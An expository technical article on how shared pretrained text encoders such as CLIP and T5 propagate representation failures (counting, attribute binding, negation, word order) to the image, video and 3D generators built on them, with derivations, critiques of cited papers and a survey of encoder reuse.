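# Shared pretrained components and the spread of failures across generative systems

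## How one pretrained encoder comes to serve many generators

A text-to-image system produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Closely related systems produce video clips or three-dimensional scenes. Most developers of these systems take a text encoder, the part that turns the prompt into vectors of numbers, from an earlier project and train the remaining parts around it. A pretrained model that several separately built systems reuse in this way is a shared component. The best-known is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) of OpenAI described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. Google's language model T5 and, more recently, Alibaba's Qwen models are also used as text encoders.

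Reusing a pretrained encoder saves a lot of money, but it also means that the systems built on it can share its flaws. For example, if an encoder gives nearly the same vectors to "a few cups" and "many cups", every system that uses it may draw the wrong number of cups.

### From prompt to picture

The first version of Stable Diffusion, an openly released image system from 2022, uses CLIP. When a user enters the prompt "a table with a few cups", a tokenizer converts it to lower case and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 49,152 entries. The tokenizer then adds a marker at each end. CLIP accepts at most 76 tokens, a limit Radford and colleagues chose to save computation.

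The text encoder is a transformer, the type of neural network used in current language models. It assigns a vector to each token and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, where each position takes in information from the positions before it. The output is one vector per token, and these vectors are called the token embeddings. Only the end marker has the whole prompt before it, so CLIP's developers used the vector at that position, after a final rescaling and projection, to represent the whole prompt. This vector is called the pooled embedding.

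Generators differ in which of the encoder's outputs they use. Stable Diffusion uses the full sequence of token embeddings, according to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*. Google's Imagen, presented in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022), uses both the full sequence and a pooled vector.

Next comes the generator, in most current systems a diffusion model, which is a network that removes noise from images. During training, developers add random noise $\epsilon$ to an image and adjust the network until it can predict that noise from three inputs: the noisy image $z_t$, the noise level $t$ and the embedding $\tau(y)$ of the caption $y$. The quantity they minimise is

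$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y)) \rVert^2\right].$$

To make a new picture, the system starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at a time, often over about 50 steps.

The embedding enters the network through cross-attention, a mechanism that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, added to diffusion models for this purpose:

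$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V.$$

The network computes the queries $Q$ from the unfinished image, and the keys $K$ and values $V$ from the token embeddings; $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. At each location in the image, the softmax turns the match between query and keys into weights that add up to one, and the location receives the values mixed in those proportions. So a patch of tabletop can draw mostly on the vector for "cups". The generator receives the prompt only as the embeddings $\tau(y)$.

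Most systems then amplify the prompt's influence with classifier-free guidance. During training, developers drop the caption from some examples, for instance a tenth, so that the same network also learns to remove noise without a prompt. At each step of generation, the system computes one prediction with the prompt and one without, and combines them as $w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, \tau(y)) + (1-w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t)$. A weight $w$ above 1 pushes the image further towards the prompt than the prompted prediction alone would. This strengthens whatever the prompt's embedding carries, including its errors. Saharia and colleagues found that larger weights improve the match with the text but eventually produce oversaturated, unnatural pictures.

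Stable Diffusion generates a compressed version of the image. For a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, the generator works on a grid of 64 by 64 positions with four numbers each, which is 48 times fewer numbers than in the full image. A decoder then expands the finished grid to full size in a single pass. Rombach and colleagues listed as an advantage of their design that developers need to train the decoder and its matching image encoder only once and can reuse them for many diffusion models.

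Text-to-video systems keep the first steps unchanged. *Survey of Video Diffusion Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a pretrained text encoder followed by a generator with extra attention layers that link the frames of a clip. Some developers reuse much more than the encoder. They start from a complete image generator and add layers to handle time, or they reuse Stable Diffusion's image compression. *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the same outline for text-to-3D systems, which tend to encode the text with a model that represents text and images together and then run a guided diffusion process.

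### What CLIP learns, and what it can leave out

CLIP consists of two encoders, one for images and one for text, whose outputs have the same length and so allow direct comparison. The measure of comparison is cosine similarity. For two vectors $u$ and $v$,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert},$$

which equals 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed.

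Radford and colleagues collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. To cover many visual concepts, they searched for text containing any of 500,000 queries and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query. Training then proceeded in batches of 32,768 pairs. For each image in a batch, CLIP has to pick out the true caption from all the captions present, and for each caption the true image. In the notation of *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (2026), with image embeddings $v_i$ and caption embeddings $t_i$ rescaled to length one, the first half of this contrastive objective is

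$$L_{I \to T} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp(v_i \cdot t_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(v_i \cdot t_j/\tau)}.$$

Here $\tau$ is the temperature (unrelated to the encoder $\tau(y)$ above), which CLIP learns along with its other parameters. The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right caption. The second half swaps images and captions, and the full loss is the average of the two halves.

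This formula relates captions to each other only through images, and by design this brings some captions close together. According to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), the aim is for images with similar descriptions to receive similar features. Photographs of tables with few cups and with many cups share most of their content, so their captions end up close together.

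*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022) argues that a model can reach a low contrastive loss without using word order, because training data seldom contain captions with similar words that the model must tell apart. A bag of words records which words occur but not their order. If a batch contains one caption about a dog chasing a cat, and thousands about kitchens, bridges and football, the model can match that caption to its image without representing which animal is chasing the other.

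The instructive cases, in which a caption shares a batch with a near miss such as the same sentence with dog and cat exchanged, are rare. If batches are random draws, a given caption shares a batch with about a million wrong captions over CLIP's 32 passes through the data, and the expected number of times it appears with one particular near miss is about 0.003. Even a caption with a thousand near misses in the data would appear with one of them only two or three times in all of training. Even then, a small difference in similarity is enough for the model to separate the two. CLIP's temperature could multiply similarities by up to 100, and at that setting a gap of 0.05 in cosine similarity makes the right caption about 150 times as probable as the wrong one.

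Radford and colleagues chose CLIP's training method by how fast it led to good image classification. In their comparison, a model that predicted captions as an unordered set of words learned to recognise the categories of ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, three times as fast as a transformer that predicted the exact wording. Switching from prediction to the contrastive objective, still with unordered words, made learning another four times as efficient. The released CLIP uses a transformer for text, but they increased only its width as they scaled up the image encoder, because they found performance less sensitive to the text encoder's size.

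Measurements on finished encoders fit this account. *Which Negatives Matter?* (2026) contains pairs of captions for different photographs, such as two different sports cars or two different white horses, with cosine similarities of 0.93 to 0.97 in the text encoder of Long-CLIP, a variant for long descriptions. These pairs were chosen to be striking, from near the 90th percentile of similarity, and captions for two white horses should be fairly close anyway. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) provides more informative evidence by testing word order. It shows that a caption and a permuted version have similar text embeddings, but that applying a learned matrix to the embeddings moves them apart. The text embedding therefore retains at least some information about word order, even where comparison with an image does not reveal it.

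Tong and colleagues use the term erroneous agreement for two inputs that differ in meaning but produce the same output. For a text encoder, that means the same or nearly the same embedding. Whether two embeddings are too close depends on what the next part of the system can still extract from them. The difference between pooled and token embeddings matters here because CLIP's loss acts only on the pooled embedding. The last layer's vectors at all the other positions never enter the loss. Stable Diffusion's generator depends on those vectors, even though they are in effect a by-product of CLIP's training.

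### Why developers freeze and reuse encoders

Freezing a component means leaving its weights unchanged while training the rest of the system. In the original latent diffusion work, Rombach and colleagues trained their text encoder jointly with the generator. Imagen's developers froze theirs, and Stable Diffusion's model card credits the Imagen paper for the choice of a fixed, pretrained encoder.

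The first reason to reuse an encoder is that training one takes a lot of computation. Stable Diffusion uses the text encoder from the largest of Radford and colleagues' CLIP models with a transformer for images, which took 12 days to train on 256 graphics processors, or about 3,070 processor-days. CompVis report that training Stable Diffusion took 150,000 processor-hours, or about 6,250 processor-days, on a newer type of chip. A team that had to train its own encoder would need a large amount of extra computation before it could start training the generator. Freezing the encoder also saves computation while the generator trains, because a frozen encoder gives the same caption the same embedding every time. As Saharia and colleagues pointed out, developers can therefore compute all the embeddings once, in advance, and the encoder then uses almost no computation or memory during training.

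The second reason is that captioned images are scarce compared with plain text. A language model has already learned from far more text than any collection of captions contains, so a developer who reuses its encoder benefits from that text without having to process it.

Another reason to keep the encoder fixed is stability. A generator learns to associate particular vectors with particular visual content, and if the vectors change during training, it has to keep relearning the association. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) dealt with a small version of this problem in *GRAN-TED*, where they kept the language model fixed but combined the outputs of its layers with learned weights. They argued that letting those weights change throughout training would give the generator a moving target, so they trained the weights for an initial period and then froze them.

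A generator trained with only one fixed set of embeddings is fitted to that set, including its quirks, which can be a problem after release.

None of these reasons is specific to CLIP, and developers have looked for encoders that handle language better. Saharia and colleagues compared CLIP with T5, which Google trained on text alone. The two performed about equally on captions from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. On DrawBench, a set of 200 harder prompts that test such things as counting, colours and spatial relations, human raters preferred the images made with the largest T5 encoder, for both quality and fidelity to the text. Enlarging the text encoder also helped more than enlarging the image generator.

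*oboro* (2025) recounts that some later systems combine CLIP with T5. Others have since moved to large language models, or to vision-language models, which take images as well as text as input. Li and colleagues, for example, selected a Qwen vision-language model and trained it further. They report that systems with such encoders still produce the wrong number of objects, misread relations, attach attributes to the wrong thing and ignore negations, all of which were familiar failures in 2022. Changing the encoder also does not end the dependence on a shared component, since many developers may adopt the same new one.

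### One component, several roles

Encoding a generator's text input is only one use of a model like CLIP. Xiang, Yang and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Native Success*, distinguish three outputs that other systems can take from it: the image features, the text features and the image-text score, which is the cosine similarity of the two features multiplied by a learned constant. A downstream system's interface is how it uses the component. Conditioning a generator relies on the text features. A classifier trained on top of CLIP's image encoder relies on the image features and may never run the text encoder, in which case a defect confined to the text encoder does not affect it.

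Search systems rank images by CLIP score, and a system that generates several candidates can select the one with the highest score. Researchers also use the score to evaluate generators, and it was one of the two main automatic measures for Imagen. If CLIP gives the same text embedding to "a few cups" and "many cups", every image receives the same score for both captions, so the score cannot show whether a generator drew the wrong one. Saharia and colleagues knew that CLIP counts poorly, and partly for this reason they also relied on human raters.

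Finally, a pretrained model can be used to select training data for other models. CompVis trained later versions of Stable Diffusion on images that an automatic estimator had rated above 5 for aesthetic quality. Image-text scores can also be used to filter data, by discarding pairs that score below a threshold. A defect in a filter would affect the new system through its training data, and replacing the filter after training would not undo that effect.

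### Three claims

Tong and colleagues searched CLIP's text encoder for erroneous agreement, then tested the resulting prompts on image, video and 3D systems.

They argued that reusing a component such as CLIP may add risk, because its defects pass downstream and the same inputs then cause failures in many systems at once. They linked this to earlier work on algorithmic monoculture, in which many parties rely on the same or similar algorithms and so make the same errors. They wrote that the systems they tested "all (likely) rely on CLIP", hedging because not every company discloses its encoder. Two systems can fail on the same prompt because they share an encoder, because they learned from similar captions, or because the prompt is hard for any system. Only the first kind of failure is inherited, meaning that a defect in the component causes it.

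Their second claim is that repair after release is often insufficient. They argue that correcting CLIP's embeddings would not be enough, because most downstream models would need retraining on the new ones. This follows naturally from freezing the encoder, but they did not run a repair experiment to test it. The need for retraining depends largely on how far a correction moves the embeddings that already work, and on whether an easily trained component between encoder and generator could compensate for the change.

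Based on these two premises, they recommended testing and updating components more rigorously before deployment if many systems are likely to reuse them. The recommendation depends on both premises. If few defects passed downstream, testing the encoder would reveal little about the products, and if repair were easy, developers could reasonably release first and correct later.

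## Theory: what a generator can and cannot recover from its encoder

A generator that reads only embeddings cannot distinguish two prompts whose embeddings are exactly equal, because it receives the same input for both. If the embeddings are merely close, it is much less certain that the generator will treat the prompts alike.

### Identical embeddings

Suppose a generator returns the image $G(\tau(y), z)$, where $\tau(y)$ is again the prompt's embedding and $z$ stands for all the random numbers used during generation. If $\tau(y_1) = \tau(y_2)$ and the generator receives nothing else of the prompt, it returns the same image for both prompts when $z$ is the same. The two prompts therefore have the same output distribution. This holds for any size of generator, any architecture and any amount of training. Classifier-free guidance cannot distinguish the prompts either, because its second prediction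 uses no prompt. The decoder cannot, because it works only on the generator's output.

Exact collisions, where different prompts have identical embeddings, happen with CLIP. Its tokenizer converts text to lowercase, so "a picture of Turkey" and "a picture of turkey" have the same embedding. In *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, Tran and Rossetto (2025) found that changing the case of an image search query left the results of most CLIP variants unchanged. Two long prompts that differ only beyond the token limit also collide if the system cuts off the excess.

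To work out what a collision costs, let $A$ be the set of images that are correct for one prompt and $B$ the set that are correct for the other, and suppose that no image is in both. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the two output distributions. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any set of images. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same image. The two success rates then satisfy

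$$P(A) + Q(B) = P(A) + P(B) + \left[Q(B) - P(B)\right] \le 1 + \mathrm{TV}.$$

The sum $P(A) + P(B)$ cannot exceed 1 because $A$ and $B$ do not overlap, and the bracketed term cannot exceed TV by definition. If the embeddings are identical, TV is 0, so the average success rate over the two prompts is at most 50%. If TV is 0.2, the average is at most 60%.

A system can do worse than this. A generator that draws an empty table for both "a few cups" and "many cups" is always wrong. One that always draws many cups fails only on "a few cups", so a tester who tries only "many cups" will miss the failure. If $k$ prompts with mutually exclusive meanings share an embedding, their success rates still add up to at most 1. Five prompts that ask for one, two, three, four and five cups would average at most 20%. If two prompts share an embedding and some images fit both, the bound rises to 1 plus the probability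 of drawing such an image. Five cups might pass for either "few" or "many", so exact numbers make a cleaner test than vague quantifiers.

Tong and colleagues count a pair of prompts as a failure if either picture is wrong. If the system draws one picture per prompt with independent noise, a pair with identical embeddings therefore fails at least 75% of the time, because the chance that both pictures are right is at most one half times one half. With a total variation distance of 0.2, the minimum is 64%. A user who generates four pictures and keeps the best can do much better than the bound, but only by knowing what the prompt meant. Choosing by CLIP score would not help, because the score relies on the same colliding embeddings.

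The inequality also implies that if a system succeeds 90% of the time on each of two prompts, TV is at least 0.8, so the encoder must have passed on the difference between them. Low success rates are harder to interpret, because a generator can fail to use a difference that is present in its input.

### Nearly identical embeddings

Once two embeddings differ at all, the argument above sets no limit. However close they are, there is some function that turns one into pictures of a few cups and the other into pictures of many. A bound for near-collisions needs an extra assumption about the generator, for example that its output changes smoothly with the embedding:

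$$\mathrm{TV}(P_u, P_v) \le L\,\lVert u - v \rVert$$

for all embeddings $u$ and $v$ and some constant $L$. The two success rates then add up to at most $1 + L\lVert u - v\rVert$, and everything depends on the size of $L$.

Tong and colleagues treat two captions as a near-collision when their cosine similarity is above 0.88, a threshold they chose by comparing similarities with failure rates. For unit vectors, $\lVert u - v\rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos(u,v)$, so a cosine of 0.88 corresponds to an angle of about 28 degrees and a distance of $\sqrt{0.24}$, or about 0.49. That is about a third of the distance between perpendicular vectors, which is 1.41. At a distance of 0.49, the bound limits average success to 60% only if $L$ is 0.41 or less, and it sets no limit if $L$ is above 2.04.

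Even a moderately competent generator needs an $L$ well above 0.41. To never confuse two captions with a cosine of 0.80, which are 0.63 apart, it needs an $L$ of at least 1.58. At that value, its average success rate for a pair with a cosine of 0.88 could still be as high as 89%.

So whether 0.88 is high depends on how similar captions usually are. In *Diversity and Diffusion* (2023), CLIP similarities between different prompts ranged from 0.70 to 0.90, which puts 0.88 inside the normal range. This is only a rough baseline, because prompts with a common template or subject are more alike than unrelated captions would be. One likely reason for such high values is that CLIP's embeddings are off-centre, a finding from earlier work that Tran and Rossetto cite. They share a large common component, which raises every cosine. If unrelated captions score 0.80 for this reason, then removing the common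 component from a pair at 0.88 leaves a cosine of

$$\frac{0.88 - 0.80}{1 - 0.80} = 0.40.$$

If unrelated captions scored 0.20, the same calculation would give 0.85. A similarity of 0.88 is therefore not evidence of lost information until someone measures how similar unrelated captions usually are with the same encoder. Tong and colleagues kept only caption pairs that a separate language model rated as sufficiently different. The captions therefore probably differ in meaning, but CLIP's vectors may still record the difference.

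The smoothness assumption is doubtful for diffusion models. Cross-attention multiplies the embeddings by learned matrices, which can enlarge a small difference in any direction that proved useful in training. Guidance enlarges it further. Subtracting the guided predictions for two prompts at the same noisy image cancels the unprompted part and leaves $w\,(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,u) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,v))$, where $w$ is the guidance weight. A weight of 7 makes the difference seven times as large, and the effect can build up over the roughly 50 steps.

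Training also rewards a generator for using small differences in the encoder's output, provided they come up often. Suppose two captions are equally common and their correct noise predictions are $a$ and $b$. A generator that cannot tell them apart does best to predict the average, which adds $\lVert a-b\rVert^2/4$ to its squared error. Learning the distinction reduces the average training error by this amount times the share of training examples where the distinction matters. For a rare contrast the reduction is close to zero, so the generator may well give similar predictions for the two similar encodings. A near-collision in the encoder is therefore most likely to do harm where the generator's own training data are sparse.

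Pham, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *A Hidden Semantic Bottleneck in Conditional Embeddings of Diffusion Transformers* that a generator can use small differences between embeddings. They studied diffusion transformers, a widely used generator design. In models that draw a requested ImageNet category, the embeddings of different categories had cosine similarities above 0.99, which is a distance of less than 0.15. In models that generate images from a pose or audio from a video, the similarities were above 0.999. A small subset of the dimensions carried most of the meaning, and removing up to two thirds of the dimensions had little effect on quality. These models learned their embeddings during training, so the result does not show that a generator can distinguish a frozen text encoder's embeddings equally finely. But it does show that two embeddings with a cosine similarity of 0.99 can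 produce different pictures.

Small movements can also have large effects in image search, although the evidence here does not measure a generator. Tran and Rossetto ran 190 queries against about a million video frames and repeated them with small edits. Even adding a full stop changed the results. A frame's score can change by no more than the distance the query has moved, but many frames have almost equal scores, so a tiny change is enough to reorder them. Tran and Rossetto also divided the change in ranking by the cosine distance between the original and edited queries, and found the most disproportionate changes for trivial edits such as punctuation. This is partly a result of the formula. For nearby vectors, cosine distance is half the square of ordinary distance, so even if the change in ranking were exactly proportional to ordinary distance, the smallest edits would still get the highest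 values.

A better test of whether an embedding retains a distinction is a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the frozen embedding as input. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, probes predicted the colour of one object from the pooled embedding of a caption such as "blue cylinder and red cube". Their accuracy rounded to 100% on combinations absent from their training data, compared with 12% for guessing. CLIP's own image-text score did far worse, ranking the right caption for an image above one with the colours exchanged 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

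In a control experiment from the same work, the researchers trained another encoder only to recognise which colours were present, without linking them to objects. Probes on its text embeddings still reached 85%, so good probe results are weak evidence that CLIP has learned to link colours to objects. But the reason the information is there makes no difference to a generator. The captions described simple synthetic scenes, however, and the probes did not cover negation.

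### Pooled and token embeddings

The similarities reported for CLIP above are between pooled embeddings. The first Stable Diffusion, however, reads only token embeddings, and Imagen reads both kinds.

If two prompts have identical token embeddings in CLIP's last layer, their pooled embeddings are identical too, because CLIP computes the pooled embedding from the end marker's embedding. The reverse does not hold, since two sequences can agree at that position and differ everywhere else.

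In CLIP's text encoder, later words do not affect earlier positions, so the vector at the second word depends only on "a dog" in the prompt "a dog chasing a cat" and only on "a cat" in "a cat chasing a dog". Even if the two prompts had the same vector at the end marker, a generator that reads the whole sequence would receive different vectors at the second word, which could let it distinguish which animal comes first. It would still have to learn that the animal before "chasing" is the one doing the chasing.

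Comparing whole sequences by cosine similarity can mislead in the same way. If two sequences of 50 unit vectors are identical except at one position, where the vectors are perpendicular, their cosine similarity is 0.98.

In *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, Li, Koh and Du (2024) measured how much this choice can matter for LLaVA-1.5, a language model that answers questions about images and receives them through a frozen CLIP encoder. The model normally reads 576 vectors, one for each patch of the image. They trained another version that received only CLIP's single summary vector. The test used pairs of images that differed in whether an object was to the left or right of another, and the model had to match both images to their captions. The normal version got 68.9% of the pairs right and the summary-vector version got 8.7%, compared with 25% for guessing.

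This undermines an inference in *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), which applied the search for erroneous agreement to images. If two images had a CLIP similarity above 0.95 but a similarity below 0.6 in DINOv2, a model trained on images alone, the paper concluded that CLIP had probably encoded one of them ambiguously. Li, Koh and Du object that this compares only the summary vectors, while the patch vectors still contain the detail.

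This may be less true of text. When Li, Koh and Du modified CLIP to match image patches against all the token embeddings of a caption, its accuracy did not improve. They suspect that the method was hard to train and allowed too little interaction between the tokens. A model can have access to more detailed vectors without learning to use them.

### The argument that no CLIP-like space can be ideal

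*Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2025) argues that retraining cannot fix CLIP's weaknesses because they come from the geometry of its embeddings. The paper says an ideal space should represent basic descriptions, the binding of attributes to objects, spatial relations, and negation. According to the abstract, no CLIP-like space can represent any two of these at once.

Kang and colleagues analyze a simplified world. Every image and every text becomes a vector of length one in $N$ dimensions, different inputs receive different vectors, and cosine similarity is the only measure of meaning. There are at most $N$ kinds of object, none of which is a subtype of another, and each has one representative image and one text. The encoders are perfect, meaning that they put every input in its ideal place if one exists. They reason that requirements that contradict each other even in this world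 must also do so in the real one.

Correct description requires, for example, that an image of a car and a ball be closer to the text "car" than to the text "chair", and that a red car be closer to a black car than to a ball. Lemma 1 derives where an image of two objects $x$ and $y$ should go. Kang and colleagues look for the vector that is as similar as possible to both objects and as dissimilar as possible to all the others. Assuming that the vectors of all the objects roughly cancel out, the answer is the sum of the two, rescaled to length one:

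$$i(x,y) = \frac{i(x) + i(y)}{\lVert i(x) + i(y) \rVert}.$$

Lemma 2 adds attributes. An attribute $a$ should move an object's vector slightly towards the text embedding $t(a)$, so they write $i(x_a) = (1-\delta)\,i(x) + p\,t(a)$, with $\delta$ small and $p$ the same for both objects. For a red car and a black ball, the combined vector is then proportional to

$$(1-\delta)\left(i(x) + i(y)\right) + p\,t(a) + q\,t(b).$$

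A black car and a red ball give exactly the same sum. The embedding has lost track of which object has which colour.

The other three lemmas apply similar reasoning to space and negation. According to Lemma 3, an image that shares an object's location with one image and a spatial relation with another cannot be close enough to both. In Lemma 4, "beside" lies halfway between "left of" and "right of", at the same point as the two objects in no particular arrangement. In Lemma 5, the best place for "not a chair" is directly opposite "chair", so "not a chair" and "not a penguin" are exactly as dissimilar as "chair" and "penguin", even though many pictures fit both negations.

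The claim in the abstract is stronger than these proofs support. They address conflicts between description and each of the other three abilities, but not, for instance, between binding and spatial relations. The central step also has a gap, because Lemma 1 replaces the conditions for description, which are strict inequalities, with the optimum of one particular objective. If a vector satisfies a finite set of strict inequalities, so does every vector close enough to it. An encoder could therefore shift the vector for the red car and black ball slightly in one direction and the vector for the black car and red ball slightly in another, and satisfy the stated conditions for both description and binding. Kang and colleagues allow only random deviations from their formula, but a trained encoder could deviate systematically, depending on which colour belongs to which object.

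The linear probes recovered colours from CLIP's image embeddings with 96% accuracy, which suggests that the embeddings contain something of this kind. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* also reports that multiplying the text embeddings by a learned matrix raised the accuracy of choosing between correct and exchanged captions from 58% to 95%, although Kang and colleagues predict that re-projecting the embeddings cannot help. Performance on images of single objects fell slightly, so there may be a trade-off between these abilities, but it is far too mild to make them incompatible.

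Even a complete proof would have little bearing on generators. Many of the conditions concern which cosine similarity is larger, but a generator does not compare prompts with finished pictures by cosine similarity. It only needs embeddings that differ enough for it to learn the difference. The one result that would matter is the exact coincidence of embeddings in Lemma 2, but those are image embeddings, and a text-to-image generator takes text embeddings as input.

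The argument assumes one vector per input, so it does not apply to generators that read token embeddings. Kang and colleagues use token embeddings in their own remedy for this reason. They keep CLIP frozen, calculate the similarity of every token embedding to every patch embedding, and train a small network on the resulting table. On WhatsUp, a test of spatial relations where guessing gives 25%, this raised accuracy from 30.5% to 62.6%. A small network trained on the pooled embeddings with the same data scored 25.4%. Part of the gain came from replacing the table's rows for words such as "left" with fixed patterns; without this, accuracy was 48.6%.

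### When a collision does not pass downstream

The bound for identical embeddings applies only if the shared encoder is the generator's sole source of information about what the user wants. Many systems have another source or change the encoder.

If a generator uses the outputs of two encoders, two prompts collide only if they collide in both. An encoder that preserves capital letters, for instance, separates "Turkey" from "turkey" even if CLIP does not. But a second encoder helps only where its weaknesses differ from the first's. Tong and colleagues found that most of the prompts they had selected for failures on CLIP-based systems also failed on DeepFloyd, which uses T5.

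In some systems, a language model rewrites the prompt before it is encoded, so the embedding is $\tau(r(y))$, where $r$ is the rewriting step. Changing "a few cups" to "three cups" may avoid a collision. The bound applies to the rewriter and encoder together, so a rewriter that turned both "a few cups" and "many cups" into "cups" would itself create a collision.

Developers can also train the encoder along with the generator, as Rombach and colleagues did. The generator's training loss then trains the encoder to represent captions differently when they need different pictures, and the resulting encoder differs from the one other systems use. If it started from the shared weights, though, it may still represent distinctions that are rare in the training data as weakly as before.

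A reference image can supply what the text embedding lacks. A user who uploads a photograph of a table with three cups has told the system how many cups to draw, however the encoder represents "a few". If the user supplies the same photograph with both prompts, however, the generator still receives identical inputs and the bound still holds. If the system encodes the photograph with CLIP's image encoder, the generator also lacks any details missing from that embedding.

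## Surveys of how widely pretrained components are reused

How far a defect in an encoder could spread depends on which generators contain that encoder, and on how they use it.

### Encoders in fourteen generators

Developers of open systems usually name the encoder in a paper or model card, because users need it to run the system. Companies that only sell access to a system often do not disclose which encoder it uses.

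The table lists the main versions of Stable Diffusion and some other generators. The first Stable Diffusion used the text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14. OpenCLIP is a separate project that trained new models with CLIP's method on other data. umT5 is a multilingual relative of T5, and DINOv3 is the successor to DINOv2.

| System | Output | Year | Encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | image | 2022 | CLIP ViT-L/14 |
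| Imagen | image | 2022 | T5-XXL |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | image | 2022 | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | image | 2023 | CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenCLIP ViT-bigG/14 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | image | 2024 | CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenCLIP ViT-bigG/14, T5-XXL |
| FLUX.1 | image | 2024 | CLIP ViT-L/14 (pooled embedding only), T5-XXL |
| HunyuanVideo | video | 2024 | CLIP ViT-L/14 (pooled embedding only), a multimodal language model |
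| TRELLIS | 3D | 2024 | CLIP ViT-L/14 for text, DINOv2 for images |
| Wan 2.1 | video | 2025 | umT5-XXL; a CLIP image encoder when the user supplies a picture |
| Qwen-Image | image | 2025 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | video | 2025 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, plus a small T5 variant for text that should appear in the picture |
| FLUX.2 [dev] | image | 2025 | Mistral Small 3, a vision-language model |
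| TRELLIS.2 | 3D | 2025 | DINOv3 for images; no text input |
| FLUX.2 [klein] | image | 2026 | Qwen3 |
| Midjourney, Sora | image, video | | undisclosed |

Six of the fourteen systems with known encoders contain the text encoder of CLIP ViT-L/14, and all six date from 2022 to 2024. None of the six newer systems uses it. In this selection, developers first added T5 alongside CLIP and then replaced both with large language models or vision-language models. Wang and colleagues describe Make-A-Video, an early text-to-video system from Meta, as conditioned on CLIP's embedding space, which fits the earlier reliance on CLIP.

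Whether reuse has become less concentrated depends on what counts as the same component. Three of the newer systems use a Qwen model. Qwen-Image, from Alibaba, and HunyuanVideo 1.5, from its competitor Tencent, both use Qwen2.5-VL. FLUX.2 [klein] uses Qwen3, which has different weights, so it may or may not share an error found in Qwen2.5-VL. Similarly, OpenCLIP would not share a flaw specific to OpenAI's training run for CLIP, but it could well share a weakness that comes from the contrastive objective. Counted by individual model, the newer systems in the table are more varied than the older ones, although the Qwen family may be taking CLIP's place.

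The six systems that use CLIP ViT-L/14 also depend on it to very different degrees. Stable Diffusion 1 gets all its information about the prompt from CLIP. FLUX.1 and HunyuanVideo use only a pooled embedding from it and get their token embeddings from another model.

TRELLIS.2 has no text encoder, but it can still inherit errors from one. To turn a written description into a 3D object, a user first has to produce a picture, for instance with Stable Diffusion, which uses CLIP to encode text. If CLIP causes the picture to show the wrong number of cups, the 3D scene will too.

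A selection like this can show that a component recurs across developers and media, but estimating what share of all generated pictures passes through CLIP would require usage figures for each system, including the undisclosed ones.

### Downloads from Hugging Face

The best usage data come from Hugging Face, the main website for publishing and downloading open models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed the site's internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025. It counted at most one download per user per day and excluded models with fewer than 200 total downloads. The remaining 851,000 of the site's 1.88 million models account for 2.2 billion downloads, or 97.6% of the total.

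Downloads were highly concentrated. The researchers took the 200 most downloaded models in each of the 265 weeks, which gave 2,875 different models. These models, about 0.15% of those on the site, accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. In its spring review of the open-source field, Hugging Face (2026) attributed the same 49.6% to just the top 200 models, or 0.01% of the total. All four people credited with the review co-wrote the earlier paper, so the review most likely misstates the paper's result, and the figure for 2,875 models is safer to cite.

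Longpre and colleagues also measured concentration among developers with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares:

$$H = \sum_i s_i^2.$$

The concentration index equals 1 if one developer has all the downloads and 0.01 if a hundred developers have equal shares. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40% to 60% of downloads. Concentration then fell sharply as hobbyists and small groups published their own versions of Stable Diffusion. It started to rise again in 2025, when DeepSeek and Qwen together took 14% of recent downloads.

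These figures cover all models on the site, including chatbots, speech recognisers and image generators, so they are a poor guide to text encoders in particular. The breakdown by training method and architecture is slightly more informative. Models trained with contrastive learning, CLIP's method, rose from 2.1% of downloads in the period up to 2022 to 11.7% in 2024, then fell to 10.2% in 2025. The share for text models with T5's encoder-decoder architecture fell from 11.8% in the period up to 2022 to 4.8% in 2025, although Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 adopted T5 during that time. Both shares are imperfect measures of text encoder use in image generators, because the categories include many models unrelated to images, such as translation systems, and a T5 encoder packaged with an image generator counts as a download of the generator.

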